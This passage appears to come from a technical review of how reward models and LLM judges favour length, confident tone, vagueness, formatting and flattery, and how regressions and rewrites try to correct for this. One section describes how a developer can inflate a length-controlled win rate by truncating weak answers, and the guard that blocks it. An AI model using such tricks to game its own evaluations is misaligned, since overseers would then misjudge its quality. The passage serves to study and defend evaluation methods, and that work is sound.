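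The reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features. They agreed with people most on structure, where both strongly preferred the structured version and miscalibration was about 13%. On vagueness, they preferred the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The LLM judges also chose vague answers more often than people did. On sycophancy, the judges preferred the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

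The human baseline is weaker for vagueness than for the other four features. Paid participants judged those four, but three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise. They had defined vagueness as a flaw, so they may have been more likely than other experts to penalize it.

The vague answers may also differ from the specific ones in layout. In a published example, the vague version is a series of labelled topics, such as data use, applications and challenges, while the specific version is ordinary prose. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time in the structure test, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for labelled lists. Length is a less likely explanation, because the rewriting instruction was to make the specific version about as long as the vague one.

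Judges can prefer vague answers and still penalize hedging, because vagueness and hedging are separate features. EMBER's hedged answers are specific but express doubt, while one of the vague answers states without any doubt that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". A judge can find little wrong with such a sentence, and its range of topics can look thorough. Both results could come from a single tendency to reward answers that sound confident and cover many topics.

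The hedging tests use questions with a known answer, while the vagueness test uses open questions about a research field. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test hedging, so their results don't show how the same judges would treat a vague answer that also expressed doubt.

For the café developer, the two biases together are worse than either alone. Judges with both would mark down "the lease probably leaves you personally liable" and favour "there are important legal, financial and personal factors to consider". A model trained on those labels could become both less hedged and less candid.

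It is harder to infer whether judges would penalise a caveat in advice, ethics or medicine, because a caveat there is often part of a good answer. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests cover only tasks with verifiable answers.

The effect of hedging sometimes changed direction. The Allen Institute's reward model preferred a hedged wrong answer to a direct wrong one only 5.6% of the time in mathematics, but 62.6% of the time on a dataset of questions with plausible wrong answers. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of GPT-4's correct answers when they contained hedges. A penalty for hedging in mathematics is therefore poor evidence of how hedging affects ratings of medical advice, especially since the clinicians in the voting data tended to choose answers they thought handled uncertainty well.

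### Longer versions of the same answer

In their length test, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared longer and shorter versions of nearly the same content. Reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while the human majority preferred it in only 33.7% of pairs. In ordinary data, humans usually voted for the longer answer. The difference suggests that part of the longer answers' advantage there came from what the extra words said.

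But people agreed with each other much less on length than on vagueness. The study's agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so it cannot fall below 66.7%. For length it was 71.9%, which means only about one pair in six had a unanimous vote. A good part of the measured disagreement between reward models and people on length is probably noise in the human votes.

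Newer reward models can have the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write correct and wrong solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to be more verbose, which raised their average to 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether it sees the original or the verbose version.

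| Reward model | Prefers concise correct solution to wrong one (%) | Prefers verbose correct solution to wrong one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they had similar lengths, and it did well in the second column only because it scored long answers higher. The four newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute these losses to developers overcorrecting when they curated training data to remove a preference for verbosity.

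The result may have another explanation. The researchers rewrote the correct solution once and left the wrong one unchanged, so only the verbose solutions contain traces of the rewriting. RATE would have corrected for these traces. The small model that padded the solutions may also have introduced mistakes or repetition.

The correlation and the rewriting experiment also gave opposite results for the Skywork Llama model. On RewardBench 2, it tended to score longer answers higher (rank correlation +0.267), but in the mathematics test it gave the longer rewrites lower scores. Both results can hold if the longer answers in the benchmark contained more of what the model rewards, or if it treats length differently in mathematics. A developer who looked only at the correlation would probably have added a length penalty, which would have worsened the existing bias against longer answers in mathematics.

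*JudgmentBench* tested the effect of length by generating new answers rather than padding old ones. In its original comparisons of legal work, the output intended to be better was nearly always longer. The researchers kept each excellent output and had the model that wrote the weaker one write a replacement at the same intended quality as the original weaker output. The replacement was to be longer than the excellent output by as much as the original had been shorter. For example, if the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new target was 1,400. Lawyers who had judged the original pair then judged the new pair.

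The excellent output won 70.3% of the original comparisons and 43.7% of the new ones, so reversing the lengths was enough to turn a clear majority into a minority. To divide the original advantage into parts, the researchers use a simple model:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the excellent output's win rates before and after the reversal. $L$ is the advantage associated with being longer, and $Q$ is the advantage from everything else. The reversal changes the sign of $L$ and leaves $Q$ alone. Subtracting the second equation from the first isolates $L$, and adding them isolates $Q$:

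$$L = \frac{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}}{2} = \frac{0.703 - 0.437}{2} = 0.133$$

$$Q = \frac{p_{\text{before}} + p_{\text{after}}}{2} - 0.5 = \frac{0.703 + 0.437}{2} - 0.5 = 0.070$$

The excellent output's original win rate was 20.3 points above 50%. Of those points, 13.3 were associated with length and 7.0, or about 34%, were not, so the excellent output would win about 57% of comparisons at equal length. The 95% interval for the 34% share is wide, from 5.8% to 56.5%, because the data consists of 300 judgements by only 12 lawyers. The estimate describes human judges, so it shouldn't be applied to LLM judges.

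The researchers do not interpret $L$ as pure length bias, because extra length may add useful analysis and the new outputs may differ in quality. Suppose the extra length improved the weaker outputs and cut the excellent output's real advantage by 4 points. The formula would assign half of that loss to $L$, so the part due to length alone would be 11.3 points instead of 13.3, and the original quality advantage would be 9.0 instead of 7.0.

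The original data also gives some reason to doubt a simple length effect. If each extra word helped, the excellent output should have won most often where it was longest relative to its rival. Its win rate was 64.0% in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest, but it peaked at 70.7% in between. The researchers suggest that the lawyers may have responded more to which output was longer than to how much longer it was.

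### Removing the preferences from a reward model

If an imbalance in the training labels causes these preferences, changing the data should reduce them. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, on which their four reward models had been trained. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

In the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers conclude that training amplifies small imbalances in the data. This explanation fits jargon, which the labels favor slightly and the reward models favor more. It is less convincing for length and vagueness, where the correlation in the training labels was close to the one for people's choices in the rewritten pairs. People also tended to choose the shorter response,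 so a simple count of labels doesn't explain the reward models' preference for length.

To reduce the biases, they added 500 to 1,000 counterfactual pairs per feature to the training data and continued training the reward models. To make each pair, they took one in which neither answer showed the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. They left the chosen answer unchanged and still labeled it as preferred. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap in skew between models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

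Most of the improvement came from two features. These are the changes in miscalibration:

| Feature | Change (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

For length, the models chose the longer version less often, but there is no clear evidence that their choices matched people's more closely. The method tends to overcorrect because every added pair puts the feature in the losing answer. This trains the reward model to penalize the feature, when the aim is usually to stop it from affecting the score. A developer who did the same with hedging could end up with a model that never hedges. Other ways of building pairs put the feature in both answers or balance it between the winning and losing answers.

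Fein and colleagues changed the reward model without retraining it. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, a vector $h$, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. The researchers averaged the vectors of hedged answers and of direct ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. If $p$ is that direction, scaled to length one, they replace $h$ with

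$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

where $p \cdot h$ measures how far the answer's vector extends in the hedging direction. Two answers whose vectors differ only in that direction now get the same score. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer went from 22.6 points to about zero, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The same technique, applied to length, raised the Allen Institute model's accuracy on verbose correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%.

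A related test shows that removing the confidence directions can worsen calibration. The researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label the reward model preferred. They then correlated this with whether the model had ranked that answer first, since a well-calibrated model should favour high confidence only on questions it gets right. Removing the directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's larger Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama model. In the Llama model, the directions evidently carried information about which questions it gets right, along with any bias towards sounding sure. A half-strength correction left that model's correlation unchanged.

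*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) takes this further by choosing corrections separately for each dataset. It covers seven features, including length, confidence and hedging, and trains a small network to find where each one appears in the reward model's vectors. Word counts and similar measures are used to identify which part of the vector follows a feature. Controlled rewrites, such as making an answer longer and then shorter, are used to establish which direction means more of it. The network got the direction right 99% of the time with the rewrites and 75% without them. An extra component absorbs changes common to all the rewrites, which serves much the same purpose as RATE's second pass.

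Hedging is the least rigorously tested of the three, because length and confidence each have rewrites in both directions, while the hedging component relies entirely on natural differences between answers. That component may therefore reflect whatever tends to accompany hedging in the Skywork data, such as harder questions or less accurate answers.

The corrections then adjust the weights of the reward model's final sum. For each new dataset, the method selects up to four features that seem to influence the scores most, without using the preference labels. Liu and colleagues tested the method on five reward models using three benchmarks.

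| Benchmark | What makes it difficult | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBiasBench | Rewritten answers with a superficial appeal | 67.0 | 73.9 |
| RM-Bench-Hard | The better answer has the plainer style | 52.5 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | People preferred the shorter answer | 32.8 | 50.8 |

JudgeBiasBench, by Zhou and colleagues, is the most similar to the other experiments here. The seven subsets that Liu and colleagues use cover length, appeals to authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, emotional tone and concreteness. Assertiveness is the closest to the opposite of hedging, but Liu and colleagues report only an average across the seven subsets, so their results don't show how the reward models performed on assertiveness alone.

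Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict by selecting existing answers rather than rewriting them. It contains 1,000 pairs in which the answer people rejected was at least 30% longer than the other and had at least as much formatting. Low accuracy on this set is partly a result of the selection. A reward model that sensibly favoured longer answers when they contained more information would also do badly on pairs chosen because the longer answer lost.

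One experiment tested whether the corrections matter for training. Two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, were each trained twice by reinforcement learning, once with an original 7B reward model and once with its corrected version. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated their answers to 100 new prompts, with instructions not to reward length or a confident tone. Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model and to 285 with the corrected one. Its quality was rated slightly higher with the corrected one, at 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. For Llama-3.2-3B, quality was almost identical (4.01 and 4.02), but answers averaged 291 words with the corrected reward model instead of 318.

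On this small test, the extra words did not measurably improve quality. Claude also checked each answer for unsupported confidence, but the results tables don't include a figure for it. That figure would help show whether the shorter answers had also become more overconfident, as answers did when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.

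## What statistical length and style controls measure

Rewriting every answer in an evaluation is expensive, and the rewriter can introduce faults. Many evaluators therefore keep the original answers and verdicts and use a regression to adjust the final score. The regression estimates how much of a model's success is associated with length, then predicts what the result would be at equal length. How to interpret the adjusted score depends on why the model's answers were longer.

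### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models, has 805 instructions. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. It favoured long-winded models, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what it would be if the evaluated model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this regression to the judge's verdicts:

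$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x)=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the evaluated model, $b$ the baseline, $x$ the instruction and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The three terms add up to the *log-odds* of a win, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing, and is zero when the two are equally likely.

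The model term is the difference in general strength, and it is the same on every instruction.

In the length term, $\ell_m-\ell_b$ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions. Dividing the difference by $s$ and applying tanh gives a value between −1 and 1. This value is 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three, so the first standard deviation of extra length counts for much more than the third. Each model has its own coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$, which measures how strongly the verdicts follow length.

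The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison between model $m$ and baseline $b$. Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulties once, from all the models together, and then reused them, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores.

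To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, leave the other two as fitted, and average the predictions over all 805 instructions:

$$\text{win rate}_{\text{LC}} = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if A scores 60% against B, then B scores 40% against A.

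In their 2024 tests, the researchers asked each model to answer as concisely as possible, then normally, then in as much detail as possible. These are four of the six models, with win rates in per cent:

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
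| Mixtral 8x7B | Length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Raw | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Length-controlled | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

With the length control, GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's nearly vanished. But Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points from the request for detail, down from 15. The remaining gain could reflect a real difference in quality, since a model told to be brief may leave out something useful, making its answer worse at any length. The test can't distinguish such a loss from a length bias that the regression missed.

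Comparing the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote, gives better evidence. The length control raised the rank correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not quite significant by conventional standards ($p = 0.07$). The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were about half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places.

### The guard against truncation

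A developer can also exploit a regression that adjusts for length by cutting most of a model's answers down to a few characters and leaving intact only those that are very good and about as long as the baseline's. The shortened answers lose, but the regression attributes those losses to length. Since the only answers left near the baseline's length are very good, the regression predicts a high win rate at equal length.

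Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. To guard against this, they add a mild penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's weakness first and only the remainder to length. The penalty reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one, and hardly changed the scores of models whose answers had not been manipulated.

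The attack is an extreme case of a problem that can arise without cheating. The equal-length answers in an evaluation are not a random sample of what the model can do, because whatever determined their length may also have affected their quality.

### Style control on Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by people's votes, so its corrections for style describe people's preferences, not an LLM judge's. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added four style features to the Bradley–Terry model behind the ranking: the answer's length in tokens and its number of headers, bold passages and lists.

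$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

The strengths of the two models are $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$. Each $z_k$ is the difference between the answers on one style feature, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's weight. For length, the difference is $(\ell_A-\ell_B)/(\ell_A+\ell_B)$ before a final rescaling. Twenty extra tokens therefore give 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. The style-controlled ranking uses only the $\beta$ values.

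Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena uses the same length weight for all models. Length had by far the strongest effect of the four features. With the controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added an emoji count and five categories of tone to the model, with Gemini 2.0 Flash assigning the tone categories after reading the conversation. They fitted the extended model once with length and formatting and once without.

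| Feature | Coefficient with length and formatting | Coefficient without them |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | |
| Headers | 0.0290 | |
| Lists | 0.0201 | |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

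If one unit of a rescaled feature is one standard deviation, as is usual, the length coefficient implies that an answer one standard deviation longer beats an equally strong rival 55.9% of the time. The figure for headers is 50.7%.

The last column shows why it is risky to read any single coefficient as "the effect" of a feature. Very positive answers seem to gain about 50% more when the regression leaves out length and formatting, presumably because enthusiastic answers also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted. Under the full set of controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. Chen, Chiang and colleagues announced that Arena would soon add sentiment control to every category of its leaderboard.

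Other leaderboards have built such controls into their main ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts people's votes for differences in token count, Markdown formatting and loading time. Before adjustment, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects they read the wait as a sign of harder thinking, but acknowledges that a factor outside the regression could explain the preference.

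### What happens when hedging is added

None of these controls adjusts for hedging. AlpacaEval adjusts only for length, and Scale AI adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Li and colleagues mention words associated with refusal as a possible feature but do not use them. Arena's tone categories come closest, but they describe emotion. The "neutral" category covers calm, factual answers, which may be hedged or completely certain.

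An evaluator can also control for hedging, since Dubois and colleagues note that the regression can include extra terms for other biases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Skewed Score* proposes a Bayesian version that estimates a judge's biases along with the effect the researcher wants to measure.

Suppose a trained model wins 64% of comparisons with its untrained version, which is a log-odds of $\ln(0.64/0.36)=0.575$. Its answers are typically 80 words longer, the standard deviation of the difference is 100 words, and the length coefficient $\phi$ is 0.6, so the length term is $0.6\times\tanh(0.8)=0.398$. If we treat every comparison as typical and ignore the instruction term, subtracting the length term leaves a log-odds of 0.177, or a win rate of 54.4%. About 31% of the original 14-point gain remains.

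Now suppose the trained model also hedges more, and the judge's penalty for this contributes −0.15 to the log-odds. If the length term stays at 0.398, the part due to neither length nor hedging is $0.575-0.398+0.15=0.327$.

| Controlled features | Log-odds left | Win rate | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.575 | 64.0% | 100% |
| Length | 0.177 | 54.4% | 31% |
| Length and hedging | 0.327 | 58.1% | 58% |

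Controlling for hedging as well as length raised the estimate, because length had helped the model while hedging had hurt it. A developer who controlled only for length would have concluded that training achieved little beyond longer answers.

In a real regression, adding hedging would probably change the length term. Longer answers contain more hedges, so without a hedging term, the length coefficient combines the judge's preference for longer answers with its penalty for hedging. Separating the two may make the length term larger. If it rose to 0.45, the controlled win rate would be 56.8%, and about 49% of the gain would remain.

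In Scale AI's ranking, different controls moved Gemini 2.5 Flash in opposite directions. It ranked fifth without any style control. Controlling for length alone dropped it to tenth, because its answers are long, while controlling for loading time alone raised it to third, because it is fast. With all the controls together, it ranked eighth.

### Length is an outcome of training

When training has made a model's answers longer, length is a mediator between the model and the verdict. Dubois and colleagues treat it as one and try to estimate the model's effect on the verdict that does not pass through length. A regression can recover that effect only if it accounts for everything else that influences both the length and the quality of an answer, which it usually can't. The most obvious such influence is how much substantive content the model produced.

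Take an extreme version of the café developer's problem. On any attempt, the untrained model notices either two risks or three, with equal chances. It needs 100 words for two and 150 for three. Training teaches the model to add 50 words of padding and changes nothing else. The judge counts risks, ignores length completely and tosses a coin when the counts are equal. Four pairings are equally likely:

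| Trained answer | Untrained answer | Extra words | Trained model's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 risks, 200 words | 2 risks, 100 words | 100 | 100% |
| 3 risks, 200 words | 3 risks, 150 words | 50 | 50% |
| 2 risks, 150 words | 2 risks, 100 words | 50 | 50% |
| 2 risks, 150 words | 3 risks, 150 words | 0 | 0% |

The trained model wins half of the time, which is right, since training made it neither better nor worse at finding risks. But its chance of winning rises steadily with the number of extra words, and at equal length it is zero. This is because the answers are equally long only when the trained model found little and padded its answer, while the untrained model found more. A straight line through these points would show a strong length bias in a judge that has none. It would also give the trained model a controlled win rate of 0%, making training look harmful even though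 the two models are equally good.

In a slightly different example, the same control removes a real benefit. Suppose training teaches the model to find one more risk each time, which adds 50 words, so its answers now have three risks in 150 words or four in 200. It wins three of the four pairings and ties the other, for a win rate of 87.5%. Only the tied answers are equal in length, at 150 words each, so the win rate at equal length is 50% and the surviving share is zero.

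Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a general version of this. Suppose each answer has its own unknown quality $\theta_i$ and a fixed length $x_i$, and the judge's verdict depends on the difference in $\theta_i + c\,x_i$ between the two answers, where $c$ is the length bias. Add any number $\delta$ times the length to every answer's quality, and subtract $\delta$ from $c$. Every sum stays the same:

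$$(\theta_i+\delta x_i)+(c-\delta)x_i=\theta_i+c\,x_i$$

We therefore can't tell from the verdicts whether a judge overrates long answers or the long answers are better. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. None of the sets contained any information about $c$, even when the researchers collected 26 times as many comparisons.

AlpacaEval and Arena avoid the impasse by giving each model one strength, whereas Xu and colleagues give each answer its own. The regression can then compare a model's longer answers with its shorter ones. This requires assuming that the longer answers are no better, after adjusting for the instruction or the opponent. That assumption fails in both café examples. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that step-by-step reasoning could make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct.

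Whether the assumption does harm depends on the data. The LLMBar benchmark includes adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks more attractive. On one subset of these pairs, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, although the longer answer was better only 13% of the time. Correcting for length and format raised the judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, where the judge preferred the longer answer about as often as people did, the correction changed almost nothing.

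On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings, longer summaries were better on average, and the ranking recovered 43% of the best summaries after the length correction, down from 52%. The LLMBar figures are also a favourable case because Xu and colleagues fitted that correction using the human labels. An evaluator who has such labels can check whether a length correction improves the judge's agreement with them before using it.

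### Little overlap, and effects that vary

If the trained model's answers are nearly always longer, few comparisons are near equal length, and the controlled win rate is a prediction about cases that hardly occur. AlpacaEval's formula is especially weak here because its tanh flattens large length differences. If one model's answers are between two and four standard deviations longer than the baseline's on every instruction, the tanh varies only between 0.964 and 0.999. The length term is then almost constant and hard to distinguish from the model term, so the verdicts provide little evidence about whether length or the model itself explains the results.

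Because the guard against truncation penalizes large length coefficients, the regression would then attribute most of the advantage to the model's strength. The length-controlled win rate could therefore undercorrect most where the length difference is largest and most consistent. Reporting the spread of length differences next to that win rate would at least let readers see when this might have happened.

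Regressions of this kind also assume that extra length has the same effect on every prompt. In Arena's data, that assumption fails for tone. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time, and Chen, Chiang and colleagues think this happens when users ask the model to insult them for fun. A very negative tone presumably helps on those prompts and hurts on others. A single coefficient averages the two effects and comes out near zero, which is wrong for both kinds of prompt. Length could easily help on some prompts and hurt on others in the same way.

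Length preference also varies by judge, so a length coefficient estimated with one judge could have the wrong sign for another. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a Gemini Pro model, a Gemini Flash model and Llama tended to prefer answers that the researchers had expanded with filler (by +0.24 to +0.44), while Claude leaned toward the shorter versions (−0.12) and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer had lost real content, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

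Some recent judges may need no correction. Among the 15 judges Xu and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B had a large preference for elaborate answers and Claude Opus 4.8 had almost none. Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly preferred plain answers, and correcting for this made it a little worse at selecting the best answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 of its judges on the MT-Bench benchmark, but cautions against applying this result to other tasks or instructions. That caution seems right, because current models gave longer answers a large advantage in the medical rankings.

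The judge may also treat the trained and untrained models' answers differently, which is more awkward for someone evaluating a trained model. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works through a case in which training raises the share of acceptable answers by two points, to 65%. If the judge is three percentage points less likely to recognise an acceptable answer from the trained model, it misses an extra $0.03\times65\%$, or about 1.95 points. This turns the measured effect from a small gain into a loss of 0.25 points. Training that adds hedges could cause this error if the judge marks down hedged answers, and controlling for length would not remove it.

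### Rating scales with a ceiling

Many evaluations ask the judge for a score, often from 1 to 5, instead of a choice between answers. LLM judges often give the top score. *ConVAWG* (2026) used four LLM judges to rate generated dialogues, and 57.5% of the 171,155 ratings were 5. An answer that deserves more than 5 still gets 5, and statisticians call such a score *censored*.

Censoring can make groups that improved equally appear to differ. Suppose a developer wants to know whether candour training works as well for long answers as for short ones, using a scale that stops at 5. Before training, the short answers deserve a 3 and the long ones a 4.5. Training improves both by one point. The short answers now score 4, but the long ones, which deserve 5.5, can only score 5. *Difference-in-differences*, which subtracts one gain from the other, gives half a point. The developer wrongly concludes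 that training works twice as well on short answers, although the limit of the scale caused the whole difference.

The same thing can happen when one of the groups is a control. If a developer compares candour training with training on a neutral trait, and the two models start at different distances from the ceiling, an identical improvement will look larger for the model that started lower. Adding length to the regression won't fix this and can make it worse, since long answers tend to score closer to the ceiling.

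One remedy is a *Tobit* regression, which treats a score of 5 as "5 or more" and a score of 1 as "1 or less", and estimates the effect on the underlying opinion. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of people's attitudes to policy risks, used one as a check on ordinary regression. In its second experiment, the treatment raised the share of people choosing the highest option by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points on all seven questions. The Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones, as expected if the ceiling had hidden part of the effect. The method assumes a distribution for the underlying opinions, usually a bell curve. With more than half of the scores at the maximum, the estimates would depend heavily on that assumption.

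A simpler check for a ceiling effect is to look at cases far from the ceiling. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested whether seeing an earlier score changes a judge's own score. Scores fell by an average of 0.227 points even in cases away from the ceiling, so a ceiling effect could not fully explain the drop. It may have contributed, since scores fell more when they had started near 5.

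The steps of the scale may also be unequal. A judge might require a much larger improvement to go from 4 to 5 than from 3 to 4, but averaging the scores treats the two steps as equal. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that such averaging can reverse the sign of an estimated effect however much data there is, and recommends a model that estimates where each step falls and how strict each judge is. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, review the wider problem of using difference-in-differences on outcomes with a limited range and recommend models such as the logit, which work with odds.

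Asking judges to choose between two responses avoids the ceiling on scores and can reveal preferences that scores miss. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), every speech judge that compared recordings in pairs preferred versions made six decibels louder, but separate scores often showed no such preference. One judge's whole-number scores were too coarse to detect it.

Win rates are also limited to between 0% and 100%, so the share of a gain that survives a control depends on the units. Under AlpacaEval's control, Claude 2.1's gain from being asked for detail fell from 15.2 percentage points to 12.1, which leaves 80%. In log-odds it fell from about 1.16 to 0.67, which leaves 58%. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) has a similar example outside preference data, where the share of a benchmark advantage that failed to carry over to real data was 78.5% in percentage points, 80.3% in log-odds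 and 60.0% as a reduction in errors. In the invented example above, the units hardly matter (31% in either unit for the length control) because the win rates are close to 50%.

### Regression, stratifying, matching and assigning length

Besides using regression, an evaluator can control for length by *stratifying*, or calculating the win rate separately for comparisons where the model's answer was longer and where it was shorter, then averaging the two. *Matching* keeps only comparisons in which both answers happen to have similar lengths. The evaluator can also ask for a particular length, ideally one chosen at random for each prompt.

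| Method | Question it answers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | How often would the model win if its answers were as long as the other model's? | The formula holds at equal length, and nothing left out affects both length and quality |
| Stratifying | How often does it win if longer and shorter answers count equally? | Each group has enough answers, and those in it are typical of the model |
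| Matching | How often does it win where the lengths already agree? | Those prompts and answers resemble the rest |
| Assigning length | How often does it win when both models must write to the same length? | The models comply, and the instruction affects both of them in the same way |

Dubois and colleagues compared their regression with a stratified win rate, which agreed slightly less well with Arena's ranking (0.95 against 0.98) and was much easier to cheat. Truncating GPT-4's bad answers raised the stratified win rate by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression with its guard. The stratified win rate is also fragile without any cheating: if a model writes the longer answer on 95% of AlpacaEval's instructions, the other 5%, about 40 answers, determines half of its score.

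Matching doesn't need a formula for how length affects the judge. But it would have given the padded café model 0%, just as the straight line did, because it also relies on lengths that the models produced on their own. Neither a larger sample nor closer matching would help.

When an evaluator assigns length at random, the amount a model has to say can't influence the length it is assigned. AlpacaEval's requests for concise or detailed answers were a rough version of this, and Li and colleagues named randomised trials as a next step for Arena. A training study described later also assigned length. However, this method measures how well each model writes to an assigned length. A model that needs 200 words to explain the lease will do badly at 100, but that result doesn't tell the developer whether people are better served by the 200-word answer the model would normally give.

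Correcting only for the judge's preference requires measuring that preference separately from the quality of the answers. Xu and colleagues do this by showing the judge counterfactual pairs, which present the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. In their tests, these pairs identified the judge's preference, and did so more precisely as the number of pairs grew, while ordinary comparisons never identified it. An evaluator could estimate the length coefficient from such pairs and put it into the regression, instead of estimating it from the model's own long and short answers. The corrected win rate would then depend on how well the rewriting preserved the content.

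## How much of the gain from preference training survives a length control

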